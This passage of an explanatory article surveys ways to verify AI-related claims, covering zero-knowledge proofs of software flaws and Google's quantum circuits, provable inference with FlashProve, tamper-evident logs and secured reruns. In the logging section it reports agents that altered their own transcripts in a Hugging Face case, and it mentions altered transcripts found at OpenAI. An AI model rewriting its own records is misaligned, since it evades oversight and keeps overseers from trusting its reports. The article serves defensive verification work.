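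The proof also reveals some information. For GRIT, the verifier learned which program was faulty, what class of flaw it had, and that the error occurred within six thousand steps. That was a fairly harmless hint in 2023, but Madhavapeddy found that an AI agent can now turn such a hint about a small program into an exploit. Someone who finds a flaw in a small program should therefore probably share the proof only with the vendor.

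### Google's withheld quantum circuits

In March 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof about an attack that nobody can carry out yet. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies in a few minutes, using fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of such a machine). That is about 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. Google discussed the disclosure with the US government and withheld the circuits, which are the exact sequences of operations. It offered the proof as evidence because an unsupported estimate could itself frighten people out of cryptocurrencies.

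Google's zero-knowledge proof covered only part of its headline claim. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that Google wrote a program to simulate each secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and count its operations. The proof showed that this program had run and accepted the circuit. The circuit performs one repeated step of the attack, and the estimates of how many minutes and physical qubits the full attack needs also depend on assumptions about future hardware that no proof can verify.

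On 17 April, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that Google's original verification code accepted. It described a circuit that used none of the most resource-intensive operations, compared with at least 2.1 million in Google's circuits. The cryptography had worked, but the checking program contained mistakes that could conceal a circuit's true resource use. Google corrected the mistakes, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits found them only because Google had published the checking program with thorough documentation. Readers would have to place much more trust in a publisher that also kept this program secret.

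According to Trail of Bits, such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. These tools also fail. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines compiler bugs, which can produce a valid proof about a different program from the one readers inspected. It also recounts how the Payy protocol lost around $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal in September 2026. Payy's own part of the proof was correct, but the underlying proof system had a bug.

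On 2 June, about two months after Google withheld its circuits, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported that others had matched and improved on them. This supported Google's estimate more strongly than the proof had, because experts could now see how such a circuit works. It also suggests that the secrecy would not have delayed a capable attacker for long.

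### Proving which model wrote an answer

Outsiders testing a model often can't be sure which version answered them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), written with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, addresses that problem with a prototype, FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer to show that the committed model produced it, without revealing the weights. An evaluator could use such proofs to confirm that customers are getting the model it tested.

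Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. One high-end chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much work per chip as ordinary use of the same model, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. No company will accept that overhead for every customer. It looks more practical for an investigation, since proving a million tokens of a transcript would take about two and a half hours at 110 tokens per second, though the very long inputs that agents handle would probably slow it down.

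FlashProve can leave an honest provider unable to prove an answer that its model really gave. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas companies serve models with faster arithmetic that rounds differently, so the two versions can diverge on long answers. Song's alternative checks random samples of the real calculation, but at the default setting a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the overhead more than sixfold.

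The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team proved mathematically that the protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, the proof doesn't guarantee that the paper, the protocol and the running code all match. Someone has to compare them by hand.

A proof of this kind could show that Mythos 5 wrote a particular command, but not that the command ran or that a server sent the reply recorded in the transcript. Song explicitly says that FlashProve-Next doesn't guarantee the truth of outside tools' outputs. Investigators of an incident would therefore need other evidence to establish the damage.

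*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to test results, so that a company could prove its model's score without releasing the model. The proof would reveal an invented score, but not whether the company had tested ten models and reported the best score, or whether the model had seen the questions in training.

### Logs that the agent cannot rewrite

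A *tamper-evident log* protects a sequence of events by including in each entry a hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 400 of 1,000, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 401, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry too. A program can do that in moments. The forgery can be detected only if somebody else already holds the fingerprint of a later entry, because the rewritten log will not match it.

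The operator therefore has to regularly send the latest fingerprint somewhere else. Flux Point Studios, which sells this as a service, posts fingerprints to a public blockchain, but emailing them to an auditor would also work. If the operator sends one every hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of history.

Chaining does not protect against an entry that was false from the start. In the Hugging Face case, agents altered some of their own transcripts, and a log built from those files would have preserved the false version. The recorder has to run where the agent has no access, and it should accept new entries but refuse changes to old ones. METR sends logs from most of its platforms to a separate monitoring system, which also looks for signs of stolen accounts. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes network taps, devices that copy traffic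 outside the machines under examination. A tap would record that data left a machine regardless of what the agent wrote about it. Encryption would hide much of the content, and the taps would miss traffic on any connection that did not have one.

### Showing everything to someone else

The simplest method, which needs no cryptography, is for the publisher to show the full evidence to someone outsiders trust, who then publishes a conclusion. For an incident, the affected party is usually the best choice because it has its own logs. For a software flaw, a coordination centre such as CERT/CC can run the proof of concept and has no product to defend. A government institute can examine material too dangerous to give to either.

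The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that Anthropic shared an attack Claude had discovered on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, with HAWK's authors and coordinated with NIST and the US government before publishing. HAWK's authors have a strong reason to look for mistakes in an attack on their own work, so the attack would be hard to dismiss if they accepted it.

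Intermediaries have their own interests. A vendor may play down a flaw in its product, and a government may prefer to exploit it. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for years, until its exploit leaked and criminals used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack. Outsiders also see only the conclusion. When they read that "independent experts confirmed our findings", they can't tell who the experts were or how much of the evidence they saw.

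In a *secured rerun*, outsiders repeat the test on a system that keeps the dangerous material contained. When METR tests an unreleased model, only the researchers assigned to that evaluation can query it and read its answers, and their colleagues know the model by a code name such as "playful-panda". These rules reduce leaks, but they also leave fewer people who might notice a mistake.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a stricter system, which would release only a result in a format that both sides had agreed on beforehand, for example that an attack succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts. The developer would know that no prompts could leak. But the evaluators could not report unexpected findings that didn't fit the format, such as the altered transcripts that METR's team discovered at OpenAI.

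Special hardware can protect the data during a rerun. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that can read encrypted data only after they have been verified as trustworthy. This would let outsiders test a model but not copy it, though, as Song notes, it shifts trust to the chipmaker. A rerun also requires the original model, which the developer may have deactivated, as OpenAI did.

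### Which method suits which finding

| Finding | Most useful method | What can strengthen it | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Confirmation by the maintainer or a coordination centre, with a hash commitment until the fix | A zero-knowledge proof, if the vendor doubts the report and a program can detect the fault | That the flaw matters in real use |
| Model weakness | A secured rerun that keeps the attack private | Provable inference, to identify the model | Whoever decides which answers were harmful |
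| Incident | A log outside the agent's reach, compared with the affected party's records | A hash commitment to every transcript | That the logs cover everything the agent did |
| Capability claim | A secured rerun on tasks the developer hasn't seen | A proof that the committed model got the stated score | That the tasks resemble real work |

On the day it discovers a break-in, a company could publish a list of cryptographic fingerprints, one for each transcript of the incident, at almost no cost. Investigators who arrived weeks later could then confirm that nobody had changed a file since, and could count the files they hadn't received. With such a list, METR's team at OpenAI would have known on the first morning how many transcripts were missing.
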